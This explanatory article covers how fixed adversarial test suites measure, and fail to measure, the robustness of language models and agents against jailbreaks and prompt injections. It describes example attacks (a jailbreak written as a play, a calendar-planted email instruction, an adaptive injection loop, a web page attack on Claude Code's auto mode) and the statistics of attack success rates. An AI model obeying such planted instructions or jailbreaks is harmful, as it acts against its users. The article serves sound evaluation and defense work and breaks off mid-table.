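# When fixed adversarial test suites stop measuring the robustness of AI systems

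## What does a fixed adversarial test suite measure?

A fixed adversarial test suite is a set of attacks that testers write in advance and run unchanged on every AI system they test. These systems are mostly large language models and agents, which are language models with tools for tasks such as reading email, browsing the web or paying bills. The result is usually one number, the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that reached their goal. Developers publish this rate when they release a model, and researchers publish it when they propose a defense. A defense is anything added to a system to resist attacks, such as training, a standing instruction, a filter or a limit on what the system may do.

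As of 2026, several leading models score at or near zero on well-known suites, so those suites can no longer distinguish between these models or show improvement. Testers call this saturation. Attackers who adapt to a particular system still succeed, which is consistent with the low scores because the scores measure only how often the attacks in the suite work.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

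A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a school might set up a tutoring model to explain methods but never give out homework answers. A pupil then asks for a short play in which a teacher reads the answers aloud, and the model writes it, including the answers. Real test suites contain similar prompts, but they ask for help with malware or weapons instead of homework.

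In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act against its user. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) gives a harmless example. A user asks an office agent who else is going to a networking event. The agent looks up the event in the calendar, where an outsider has planted an instruction to email a stranger a one-line greeting, and the agent sends it. This can happen because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the calendar's contents as one continuous text, separated only by markers.

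Someone has to judge a piece of writing to decide whether a jailbreak worked. Prompt injections are easier to score because there is a record of whether the agent took a particular action, such as sending an email.

### The parts of a test

The basic unit is the scenario, which pairs one task with one attack goal. In the calendar case, the task is to answer the user's question and the attack goal is to email a stranger. A probe is a single attack input in a fixed suite, so each wording of the planted instruction is a separate probe. A scenario can have many probes, and a tester can run each probe many times. Repetition matters because most models' outputs are partly random, so a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time.

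The target system is the model plus everything around it that affects its answers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) includes the standing instructions and the settings that control randomness. A score applies to that whole configuration, and the same model can score differently with different settings.

The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. For jailbreaks, the grader usually compares the model's reply with the original harmful request and ignores how the attacker disguised it. *SoK* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, also follows this practice. Graders can disagree widely about the same attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. The attack's success rate was 96.0% according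 to a grader that looked only for the absence of refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a language model applying written scoring rules. In 31 of the 50 replies that the researchers read from one target model, the model had only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how grading errors affect the score. Let α be the true success rate of the attacks, t the share of real successes that the grader recognizes, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected score is then tα + f(1 − α). If no attack works, the expected score is f, which consists entirely of grading errors. If t is low, the score can be close to zero even for a system that attackers break regularly.

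The attacker's budget is the number of attempts, computing power, money or expert time that the test allows. It can determine which attack looks best. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewords the request with one that wraps it in nested fiction. Rewording led by 32 percentage points when it could draw up to 25 responses from the target and the fiction attack could draw only one. When the researchers limited rewording to a single line of search and allowed each attack five responses, rewording trailed by 50 points.

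The threat model is the full statement of what the attacker knows, controls and wants, and what resources they have. Hofer and colleagues vary the attacker's knowledge in two ways. A white-box attacker has the model's internal parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. An attacker may also know the exact task the user will give the agent, or may have to write one injection that works across many tasks. Fixed suites imply a threat model too, though it is rarely stated, in which the attacker works through a published list and never looks at the outputs.

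### HarmBench and AgentDojo

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which covers jailbreaks, is one of two suites from 2024 that recur throughout the later literature. It contains 510 harmful behaviors that a public model should refuse to carry out, 400 in text alone and 110 with an accompanying image. Each behavior is a goal that an attack method turns into probes. The first release compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defenses, mostly using a trained classifier as the grader. It also reserved 410 behaviors for testing and barred developers from tuning attacks or defenses on them. *HarmBench* was created partly because earlier results were hard to compare. Under the older phrase-matching graders, changing how much text the model generated could change the attack success rate by up to 30%.

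*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents under prompt injection. It contains four simulated environments (an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank), 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each task with every goal in the same environment gave 629 scenarios; Hofer and colleagues count over 900 in the version they used. A program grades each run by checking the environment afterwards, for example whether money has moved. The designers avoided using a language model as the grader because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the grader.

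*AgentDojo* presents an extensible environment and warns that a static benchmark would be of limited use. To add an attack, a researcher writes a function that takes the attacker's goal and returns the text to plant. But *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) reports that researchers evaluate most injection defenses only against the hand-written strings that come with benchmarks such as AgentDojo. Readers therefore have to check whether a defense "tested on AgentDojo" faced a fixed test or an adaptive one.

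### Three success rates

Even when the grader is settled, "attack success rate" can refer to at least three quantities. The rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Success within k attempts is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in k tries at a scenario. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading because published rates mostly count attack goals met, and researchers differ in how many tries they allow per goal.

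The third quantity has a simple formula when attempts are independent. If a single attempt on scenario i succeeds with probability pᵢ, it fails with probability 1 − pᵢ, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

and the figure for a suite is the average of this over its scenarios. Nguyen and colleagues give a sense of the growth: an attack that works 1% of the time on a given request works at least once in 90 tries with a probability of about 60%.

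In a hypothetical test, a tester runs 10 scenarios with 20 attempts each and records four successes, two in one scenario and one each in two others. The success rate is 2% per attempt (4 of 200) but 30% per scenario (3 of 10). Both rates are correct, and a developer could report either under the same heading.

The estimates of pᵢ from the log are 10%, 5% and 5% for the three scenarios that broke, and zero for the other seven. The middle column below applies the formula for success within k attempts to each scenario and averages the ten results. The right-hand column shows a common shortcut, which applies the formula once to the overall 2% rate, as if every scenario were equally hard.

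| Attempts allowed (k) | Averaged over scenarios | Shortcut using the overall 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 21.6% | 33.2% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 86.7% |

The shortcut goes badly wrong at large k because extra attempts help only where an attack has some chance of working. At 20 attempts the middle column also falls short of the 30% in the log. The log records what happened once, whereas the formula predicts a fresh batch of 20, and a scenario with a 5% rate will survive such a batch about a third of the time. (Twenty failures do not prove that the other seven rates are exactly zero, so the middle column may itself be too low.)

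Real tests show the same unevenness. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, attacked an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from late 2024, with five attacker goals. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an average success rate of 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25. If every scenario had the same 57% chance of success per attempt, 25 independent attempts would all fail less than once in a billion times. The attacks must therefore have failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded right away in others.

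Authors do not always say which rate they mean. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which proposes an injection defense, is clear about this. It runs seven attack templates on each of 130 AgentDojo scenarios, 910 trials in all, and counts a scenario as broken if any of the seven works. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a less careful earlier paper that declared one jailbreak method better than another by 89% to 31%. The higher-scoring method was given 392 sampled answers per request, while the other was given only one. A method with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

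Repetition alone can also turn a perfect score into a poor one. In Nguyen and colleagues' baseline run, Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, gave no harmful answer to any of 50 plainly worded harmful requests. The researchers then sampled 100 answers to each of the same requests. Half of the requests succeeded at least once, according to the stricter grader. Some of the sampled answers were incoherent or off-topic, so 50% may overstate the success rate, but the original zero clearly depended on how many times the testers asked.

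### Replaying a list and searching for an attack

In a fixed test, the tester runs each probe on the target system, has the grader mark the result, and resets the system before running the next. The result of one probe doesn't change the next. The procedure takes few resources, anyone can repeat it, and every system gets the same attacks.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses feedback from the defense being tested to design or optimize an attack against that specific defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most such attacks as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate attacks, scores them by running them on the live defense, selects the most promising, and updates how it proposes new ones. A human expert, a language model or a numerical optimizer can run the loop.

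AutoDojo is an adaptive prompt injection attack. Ma and colleagues start with a handful of known injections and rank them by how many user tasks each one hijacks. A language model reads the ranking, reasons about why some injections did better and what kind of defense is probably in place, and writes one new injection. The test environment plants it where the agent will read it, counts the hijacked tasks and adds the result to the ranking. After a few rounds, the procedure returns the best injection it has written. The attacker never learns which defense the agent runs and sees only how many tasks each injection hijacked. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, a filter built to detect injections, stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded.

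The formula for k independent attempts does not apply to this loop, because each attempt draws on earlier failures. When a tester saves an injection that the loop found and replays it on other systems, the injection becomes a transferred attack, which is a fixed probe for those systems.

### Averages and worst cases

Most tests of AI systems report averages, which are useful for predicting performance on ordinary inputs. Someone who tests a translation program on a sample of sentences can expect similar results on next year's sentences, because those won't have been changed to defeat the program. But an attacker chooses each input after seeing which earlier ones failed, and needs only one that works.

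The security of a system depends on the highest success rate of any attack that the threat model allows. A suite's score is the mean success rate of the attacks that somebody happened to collect, often because those attacks had worked on earlier models. The mean can't exceed the maximum, so apart from grading errors and chance, a score of 30% shows that the worst case is at least 30%, but it could be as high as 100%. Debenedetti and colleagues narrow this gap slightly with an optional measure that counts a scenario as lost if any attack in a collection succeeds, but that measure still covers only the attacks in the collection.

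Nasr and colleagues hold that a defense should be judged by how it performs against the strongest possible attacker, one who knows its design and has ample computing power. They tested twelve published defenses this way. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. This standard is demanding, and a developer worried mainly about casual misuse might reasonably settle for less. But attackers with far more modest means can also succeed much more often than a fixed test suite suggests. When CAISI ran AgentDojo's built-in attacks on the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent, the strongest succeeded 11% of the time. Its staff and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, developing them on one part of the office tasks and testing them on another. The best of these succeeded 81%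 of the time.

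## Which suites have saturated, and what does that look like?

Most attack suites saturate in a similar way. People search for attacks that beat the models available at the time and collect the successful ones into a fixed set. Developers then train new models to resist attacks of that kind, and within a few releases the newest models get close to the best possible score.

### From competition to saturation

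A contest held by the AI security company Gray Swan in late 2025 shows the early stages of saturation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in three weeks, competing for $40,000 in prizes. (An indirect injection is in material the agent reads, while a direct one comes from the user.) In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

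The organizers built a fixed set of 2,679 attacks by sampling up to nine successful ones for each combination of model and scenario. Every attack in the set had therefore already beaten at least one model. Combinations that nobody could break contributed no attacks, so a set built this way probably overrepresents the weaknesses of the easier targets.

The organizers withheld most of the attacks from the public. But to support work on robustness, they gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on models whose parameters anyone can download. Developers commonly train models by rewarding them for resisting known malicious inputs. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) warn in *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI paper about a model trained to attack other models, that collections of such inputs are small and that models quickly overfit to the patterns in them.

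The same researchers replayed human-written attacks from the 2025 contest on GPT-5.6, OpenAI's model of July 2026, and it resisted all of them. The grader recorded one success, but a human check found that this was a grading error. OpenAI had kept these attacks out of GPT-5.6's training, so the model can't have memorized them. Still, the set can't measure any further improvement in this model.

A suite may also saturate below a perfect score. Wallace and colleagues note that mislabeled or ambiguous items sometimes prevent any model from reaching 100%. If every good model resists 97% of a suite's attacks, the suite could be as saturated as one where every good model resists all of them.

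OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations. They have also saturated several of OpenAI's own benchmarks of prompt injection in developer tools and web browsing, where the latest model scores above 97%. One class of attack, in which the planted text imitates the agent's own reasoning, reached success rates of 95% or more on GPT-5.1 but succeeds less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models.

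Jailbreak suites can saturate too. Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, an entry in a database of AI tests, lists a set of 995 prompts as saturated. The prompts come from conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a model. The entry covers results for 81 models.

Dziemian and colleagues argue that security suites go out of date even faster than tests of knowledge or mathematics, because attackers change their methods too. An old suite may test attacks that no current attacker would bother to try.

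### Anthropic's retirement of ART

The clearest documented case of saturation is the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which Gray Swan developed with the UK AI Security Institute. Thousands of people refined attacks against the models then available, and Gray Swan kept a subset that worked on several models. ART has 19 scenarios, and testers report the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

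Anthropic reported ART results in its system cards, which describe a new model and the tests it went through. In November 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gave ART its own section. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June 30, still included ART for consistency but said it would no longer be the main benchmark for prompt injection. Claude models had scored near the maximum for several releases. Sonnet 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 and better than every model from other developers in the comparison. Less than four weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 dropped ART, saying it left "little signal" for telling successive models apart or comparing them with rivals.

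ART's replacement is the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with Anthropic, other model developers, CAISI and the UK institute. Its attacks come from a contest with 28 new scenarios, held after the one Dziemian and colleagues describe. Contestants tried to make agents leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make payments the user didn't intend. After removing duplicates, the builders selected 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models. ART covered only agents that call tools such as email or calendar functions, while IPI also covers coding agents and agents that operate a computer through its screen.

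Anthropic published these results in July 2026:

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The attempts come from the frozen set, so nobody adapts to the model between attempts. The success rate on a single attempt was 0.2% for Opus 5, 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. One attempt on Sol was therefore more likely to work than 15 attempts on Opus 5.

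Some scenarios were much easier to break than others, as in CAISI's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If every scenario had had the same 3.1% chance of being broken on each attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts on Sol would have succeeded about 38% of the time, not 20.0%.

Whether a suite has saturated depends on whose models are being tested. The new benchmark is already close to saturated for Anthropic's models. An attack success rate of 0.2% corresponds to only two or three of the 1,130 attacks, so the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is based on very few successes. The benchmark still clearly separates OpenAI's Sol, Terra and Luna, which are all from one generation, and a company deciding whether to run its agents on Luna would want to know about its 43.9% attack success rate.

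The test conditions probably didn't favor the Claude models, although Anthropic has an obvious interest in a table that they lead. Anthropic ran them without additional safeguards and tested the other models through their public services, which may include such safeguards.

### Why a source model's score is not comparable

Anthropic also tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on IPI but warns that the model's result isn't directly comparable, because it was one of the targets in the contest that supplied the attacks.

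A suite built from attacks that beat one model can make that model look much less robust than an equally robust one. Suppose there are 10,000 possible attacks and two models, each vulnerable to a random 100 of them. Contestants attack only model A, and the organizers build a suite from the 100 attacks that beat it. When a tester replays the suite, nearly 100% of the attacks succeed against A and about 1% succeed against B. Real models share many weaknesses, and Gray Swan deliberately chose attacks that transfer between models, so the actual bias is much smaller, but it still makes any model that served as a target look less robust.

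Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also a target, so its IPI score can't be used to measure how much Sonnet 5 improved on it. Anthropic says this in the Sonnet 5 card and treats GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were not targets, as fair comparisons.

The same bias affects how people interpret past results on any suite built from successful attacks. Every model released after the suite was frozen is in the position of model B, so its attack success rate will tend to be lower than the source models' rates even if developers have made no progress.

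### Losing the ranking and losing the meaning

A saturated suite no longer ranks systems. A suite can also fail in a separate way, when its scores no longer track how well systems resist new attacks. If every pupil in a class gets full marks on a spelling test, the test can't rank them, but they may all be good spellers. If some of the pupils had seen the word list beforehand, the test would still produce a ranking, but the ranking would partly reflect who had seen the list.

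ART seems to no longer rank Claude models against one another, but its results still reflect some differences in robustness. For the Sonnet 5 card, Gray Swan ran a one-week contest in which experts attacked a group of models in 11 new scenarios without knowing which model was which. Anthropic reports that 0.19% of attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 and 0.19% against Opus 4.8, compared with 3.08% against GPT-5.5 and 6.66% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. ART had also put the two Claude models about level and ahead of other developers' models, so the old and new attacks gave consistent results, at least for human attackers with a week to work.

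IPI still ranks models, but its ranking doesn't hold in every setting. Mythos 5 looks more robust than Sonnet 5 on IPI, at 2.6% against 5.9%. In Anthropic's own test of agents that use a web browser, attacks by professional red-teamers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5 and 0.93% on Sonnet 5. Some of this reversal may come from the browser setting rather than from the attacks being new. These rates are also for the models without safeguards, and no attack succeeded against either model when the product's strongest safeguards were on. Still, someone who used IPI scores to choose a model for browsing without safeguards would have picked the one far more vulnerable to these attacks.

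The 2025 contest attacks appear to no longer measure GPT-5.6's robustness. None of them worked in OpenAI's replay, but the 2026 attacks in IPI succeed against Sol 3.1% of the time on one attempt. The 20.0% figure makes the contrast look larger because it allows 15 attempts. The comparison is rough because OpenAI ran the 2025 replay and Anthropic ran the 2026 test, and the replay covered only agents that call tools.

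The choice of suite can also determine how much progress a developer seems to have made. On its hardest benchmark of direct injections, OpenAI reports one-sixth as many failures for Sol as for its best model from four months earlier. On IPI, which tests indirect injections, Sol (20.0%) is hardly distinguishable from GPT-5.5 (20.8%).

### The case for running fixed suites anyway

Once a fixed suite exists, running it takes only computing time. The 2025 contest needed hundreds of people, who made about 31 attempts for every success. A laboratory can replay the resulting attacks on every version of a model it trains, but holding a contest for each version would be impractical.

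Fixed suites also make results comparable. For *HELM Safety*, a Stanford project, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran 24 models through the same five suites. They complained that each developer reported safety results on its own narrow selection of tests. They cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which testers had used only 12 on the leading models by March 2024. Outside testing didn't always help, as when the UK institute published results for five models without naming them, so nobody else could check or use the findings.

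Regressions are easy to spot when the test stays the same. Anthropic left its set of 112 harmful tasks for computer-use agents unchanged between system cards. It reports that Claude Mythos Preview refused 93.75% of them (105 tasks) and its successor, Mythos 5, refused 85.71% (96 tasks). A developer can then look at the affected tasks one by one.

Scores from different dates are comparable only if the suite and its grading stay the same. Anthropic tests its coding agents with 61 malicious requests. Opus 4.8 refused 95.24% of them in the June card but 89.42% in the July card, and Anthropic attributes the difference to updates to the evaluation. That difference of nearly six points is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the four models in the July table. Anyone who compared a new model's July score with Opus 4.8's June score would have seen a decline caused by the change in the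 test.

Old attacks are also good at exposing weak systems. Fortune (2025) reported in March that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had resisted every jailbreak attempt in an audit by Holistic AI, a London company. Holistic AI called this "flawless adversarial resistance", but a test of that kind can't establish that much. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did extremely poorly on the same audit, and it failed to block a single harmful prompt in a separate one by Cisco and university researchers. A bad score on known attacks is strong evidence that a system is weak, however old the attacks are, because an attacker needs no skill to copy them.

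A current example is the Safety Index that Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched on December 1, 2026. *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index's five parts. Four are versions of public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench), and the fifth is the company's own test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The launch leaderboard lists 56 models. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out matters of judgment such as political bias. It measures refusals, so it doesn't measure resistance to prompt injection.

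A model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate, so the index also counts answers to harmless requests about the same subjects, though it gives more weight to refusals of harmful requests. *FORTRESS* (2025) similarly pairs each of its 500 public adversarial prompts, which cover national security and public safety, with a harmless counterpart. Experts wrote four to seven grading questions for each adversarial prompt. The red-teamers who wrote the prompts balanced their work across models from several leading developers, which should limit the bias against any single source model. *FORTRESS* also has a private set, which is useful because developers can train on the public one.

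Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs downloadable models locally with no safety filters. This imitates what a motivated attacker would face, since anyone running a downloaded model can leave the filters out. A proprietary model's high score may therefore be partly due to a filter in front of the model. The company calls this version of the index a starting point and plans to add more sophisticated attacks. The index will need them if the strongest models reach top scores as quickly as they did on ART.

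## What can be inferred when no attack succeeds?

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that none of 720 prompt injection attempts had succeeded against Claude Code, its coding agent. Later that month, a security researcher published an attack on the same agent that worked in most of his runs. Both reports can be correct, because the zero supports a claim only about attacks like those tested. Simple statistics show how strong that claim is, and a few checks help readers decide whether to believe the zero.

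### The auto mode case

Claude Code reads files and web pages and runs commands on its user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user to approve commands, and users approved 97% of these requests, probably often by reflex. In auto mode, a model called a classifier decides which actions to allow, instead of the user. It blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, while detectors scan incoming material for planted instructions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) includes the results of a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs.

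Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. A successful attack would make the agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or committing financial fraud. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) against GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in OpenAI's coding agent Codex with that product's automatic review.

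Anthropic attached several caveats. The attacks had been tuned on Claude Opus 4.7, which isn't among the models in the results, so every model faced attacks developed against a different one. The testers used their own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions. OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic review by the time the results came out. Anthropic also warns that auto mode cannot eliminate risk because it relies on classifiers, and it advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

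The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve everything, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the result that no attack succeeded. He also doubted that any version of auto mode could stop one kind of attack involving malicious software packages.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes as wunderwuzzi, wanted to see whether the result of zero successful attacks would hold against a targeted attack. In his attack, described in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), a user asks for a summary of a web page and the attacker's code ends up running on the user's computer. According to The Next Web's *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (2026), he tried three variants five times each, with success rates of 60% to 80%. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (2026) lists three, three and four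 successes. Rehberger called his results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed and closed his report as "Informative". By his paraphrase, the company considers auto mode a convenience with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. In this view, the real protection comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network connections. Rehberger thinks this answer is inconsistent with the publicity about a 0.00% success rate. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* defends the answer but argues that nobody should have marketed that rate as a property of the product.

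### An upper bound after zero successes

When attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run of failures would be very surprising, so a tester can rule out every p for which that run would happen less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the one-sided 95% upper bound. The 95% refers to the method, so a tester who used it on many systems would set the bound below the true rate in at most 5% of cases.

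The approximation p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three, is accurate enough for most purposes. Taking logarithms turns the equation into n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so np is about 3.

For n = 720, the exact formula gives 0.42%, or about one success in 240 attempts. If attacks succeeded at this rate, the system would still have a 5% chance of passing the whole test. An attacker who made 1,000 such attempts would expect about four successes.

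A tester needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a success to bring the upper bound on the attack success rate below 0.1%, and about three million to bring it below one in a million.

### Why ten runs of one scenario are not ten scenarios

The bound of 0.42% treats the 720 attempts as independent, but they came from only 72 scenarios, each run ten times. Repeating a scenario shows how much the agent's behavior varies from run to run, but not how the agent would handle a new scenario with a different task and a different attack. If all ten runs of a scenario always turned out the same way, the effective sample size would be 72 and the upper bound would be 4.1%, about ten times as high.

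The truth usually lies between these extremes, and a simple model shows how it depends on the kind of weakness. Suppose that a share q of all scenarios are vulnerable, and that one attempt on a vulnerable scenario succeeds with probability s. Ten runs on a vulnerable scenario then produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − s)¹⁰, so ten runs on a randomly chosen scenario do so with probability q[1 − (1 − s)¹⁰]. The 4.1% bound from zero successes in 72 scenarios applies to that product.

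| Chance of success per attempt on a vulnerable scenario (s) | Largest share of scenarios that could be vulnerable (q) | Resulting success rate per attempt (qs) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 0.63% |
| 1% | 42.6% | 0.43% |

The usual figure of 0.42% is about right if weaknesses are common but unreliable, as in the bottom row. If they are rare but reliable, as in the top row, the true rate could be ten times as high. The test can't show which row applies because every attack failed. Other evidence points toward the upper rows. CAISI's results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were uneven in this way, and Rehberger's attack worked more often than not once he had built it. This makes 4.1% the better choice for a single cautious number.

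Testing three Claude models doesn't triple the sample either, since all three faced the same 72 scenarios. Running 720 different scenarios once each would have taken the same number of attempts and justified the 0.42% bound whichever kind of weakness the agent had. But writing a new scenario takes much more work than repeating an old one.

### Which attacks the bound covers

Rehberger's samples were too small to measure success rates precisely. Four successes in five runs is a rate of 80%, but the usual exact 95% interval is about 28% to 99%. The lower end is the success rate at which four or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which four or fewer would be just as unlikely. For three successes in five, a rate of 60%, the interval is about 15% to 95%.

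But even the low ends of these intervals are far above 4.1%. If Rehberger's best variant had a 4.1% chance of working, four successes in five runs would happen less than once in 70,000 five-run tests, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

The results differ because the two tests sampled different attacks. Nobody drew the suite's 72 scenarios at random from a list of all possible attacks, so the 4.1% bound is most naturally read as applying to other scenarios that Trajectory Labs might have produced by the same method, with attacks tuned on the same older model. Rehberger built his attack around the way Opus 5 behaves in auto mode, and he could discard ideas that failed and keep the one that worked.

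The two figures can be far apart. Suppose that one in every 1,000 attacks that testers might write works every time, and the other 999 never work. A suite of 72 attacks chosen at random from this pool would record no successes 93% of the time. The upper bound of 4.1% would be correct, since the true average is 0.1%, but an attacker who found a working attack would succeed every time. A larger random suite would give a more precise estimate of the average but wouldn't reduce that attacker's success rate.

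Rehberger recounts a claim by Boris Cherny of Anthropic that layered defenses could reduce the success of indirect prompt injections to approximately zero on unseen attacks. Anthropic had not seen the 72 scenarios, so it could not have tuned auto mode to them, which rules out one important reason a good score can be misleading. But the makers of the attacks had not tuned them against auto mode either, because they had tuned them on a different model.

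People also disagree about whether Rehberger's attack belongs to the class that the suite tested. Rehberger presents it as an indirect prompt injection. Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that it isn't a classic one, because the model never follows a malicious instruction from the website, and preferred to call it a "confused environment attack". On this definition, a suite of prompt injections could keep showing zero successful attacks without ever covering Rehberger's. The user's computer would still run the same code, whatever the attack is called.

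The agent also kept changing. Trajectory Labs tested version 2.1.205 of Claude Code. In early September, after Rehberger's report, Anthropic released version 2.1.257, which automatically approves fewer kinds of action. Anthropic didn't claim in the release notes that the changes would have stopped his attack. A result of zero successful attacks applies only to the version tested, so a developer who wants to rely on it for a later version has to run the suite again.

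### Why success and failure carry different weight

One working attack proves that a defense can fail, but however many attacks fail, another might still work. A low attack success rate on a fixed suite is therefore not good grounds for trusting a defense, even though a high one is good grounds for rejecting it. Even one success in Rehberger's 15 runs would have shown that auto mode can let an attacker's code through, although it would have been very little evidence of how often that happens.

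A recorded success can be misleading. The grader may have counted a failed attack as successful, as happened when OpenAI replayed old contest attacks on GPT-5.6, or the attacker may have had access or resources that no real attacker would have. A tester can check for both problems by closely examining a single run, but no similar check can establish that an untried attack would fail.

Public statements easily overlook this difference. Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu, who said of auto mode at a conference shortly before the results came out that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Seventy-two failed attacks couldn't support a claim about every attack, and even 72,000 wouldn't be enough.

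The zero is also weak evidence that auto mode works. When the testers switched off its protections, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models with 720 attempts each, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. At this rate, all three models would record zero about one time in seven even if auto mode did nothing. The models already resisted nearly all of these attacks, which is consistent with the IPI benchmark, where 0.2% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without added safeguards. The effect of Codex's automatic review was easier to detect because attacks on Sol succeeded more often without it. The review reduced their success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

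Harder tests of the classifier did find failures. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic used these to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% across the shared and unseen attacks combined. In another experiment, auto mode let through 116 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands (11%), while human testers in the same study let through 86.4%.

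These figures measure something narrower than the Trajectory Labs result. Apollo gave the classifier the harmful action directly, whereas an attacker in the 72 scenarios had to get past the model first. A defense with two layers can record zero successful attacks because the first layer stopped them all, leaving the second almost untested. Once an attack gets past the first layer, the 7% and 11% figures are more relevant.

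### Four ways a zero can be false

The bounds so far assume that the testers would have noticed a success and that each attack had a fair chance of succeeding. When either assumption fails, a suite can record no successful attacks on a system that attackers would easily break.

**The grader misses successes.** If a grader recognizes only a share r of real successes (its recall) and never mistakes a failure for a success, the rate of recorded successes is rp, where p is the true success rate. When no successes are recorded, the upper bound applies to rp, so the upper bound on p is the bound for a perfect grader divided by r.

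Recall can be very low. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated graders with human judgments of 596 model answers from the HarmBench project. One grader was a classifier trained for the purpose, and the other three were small general-purpose language models given a short scoring rule. The last column below shows the bound for 72 scenarios, adjusted for each grader's recall.

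| Grader | Recall | Upper bound after zero successes in 72 scenarios |
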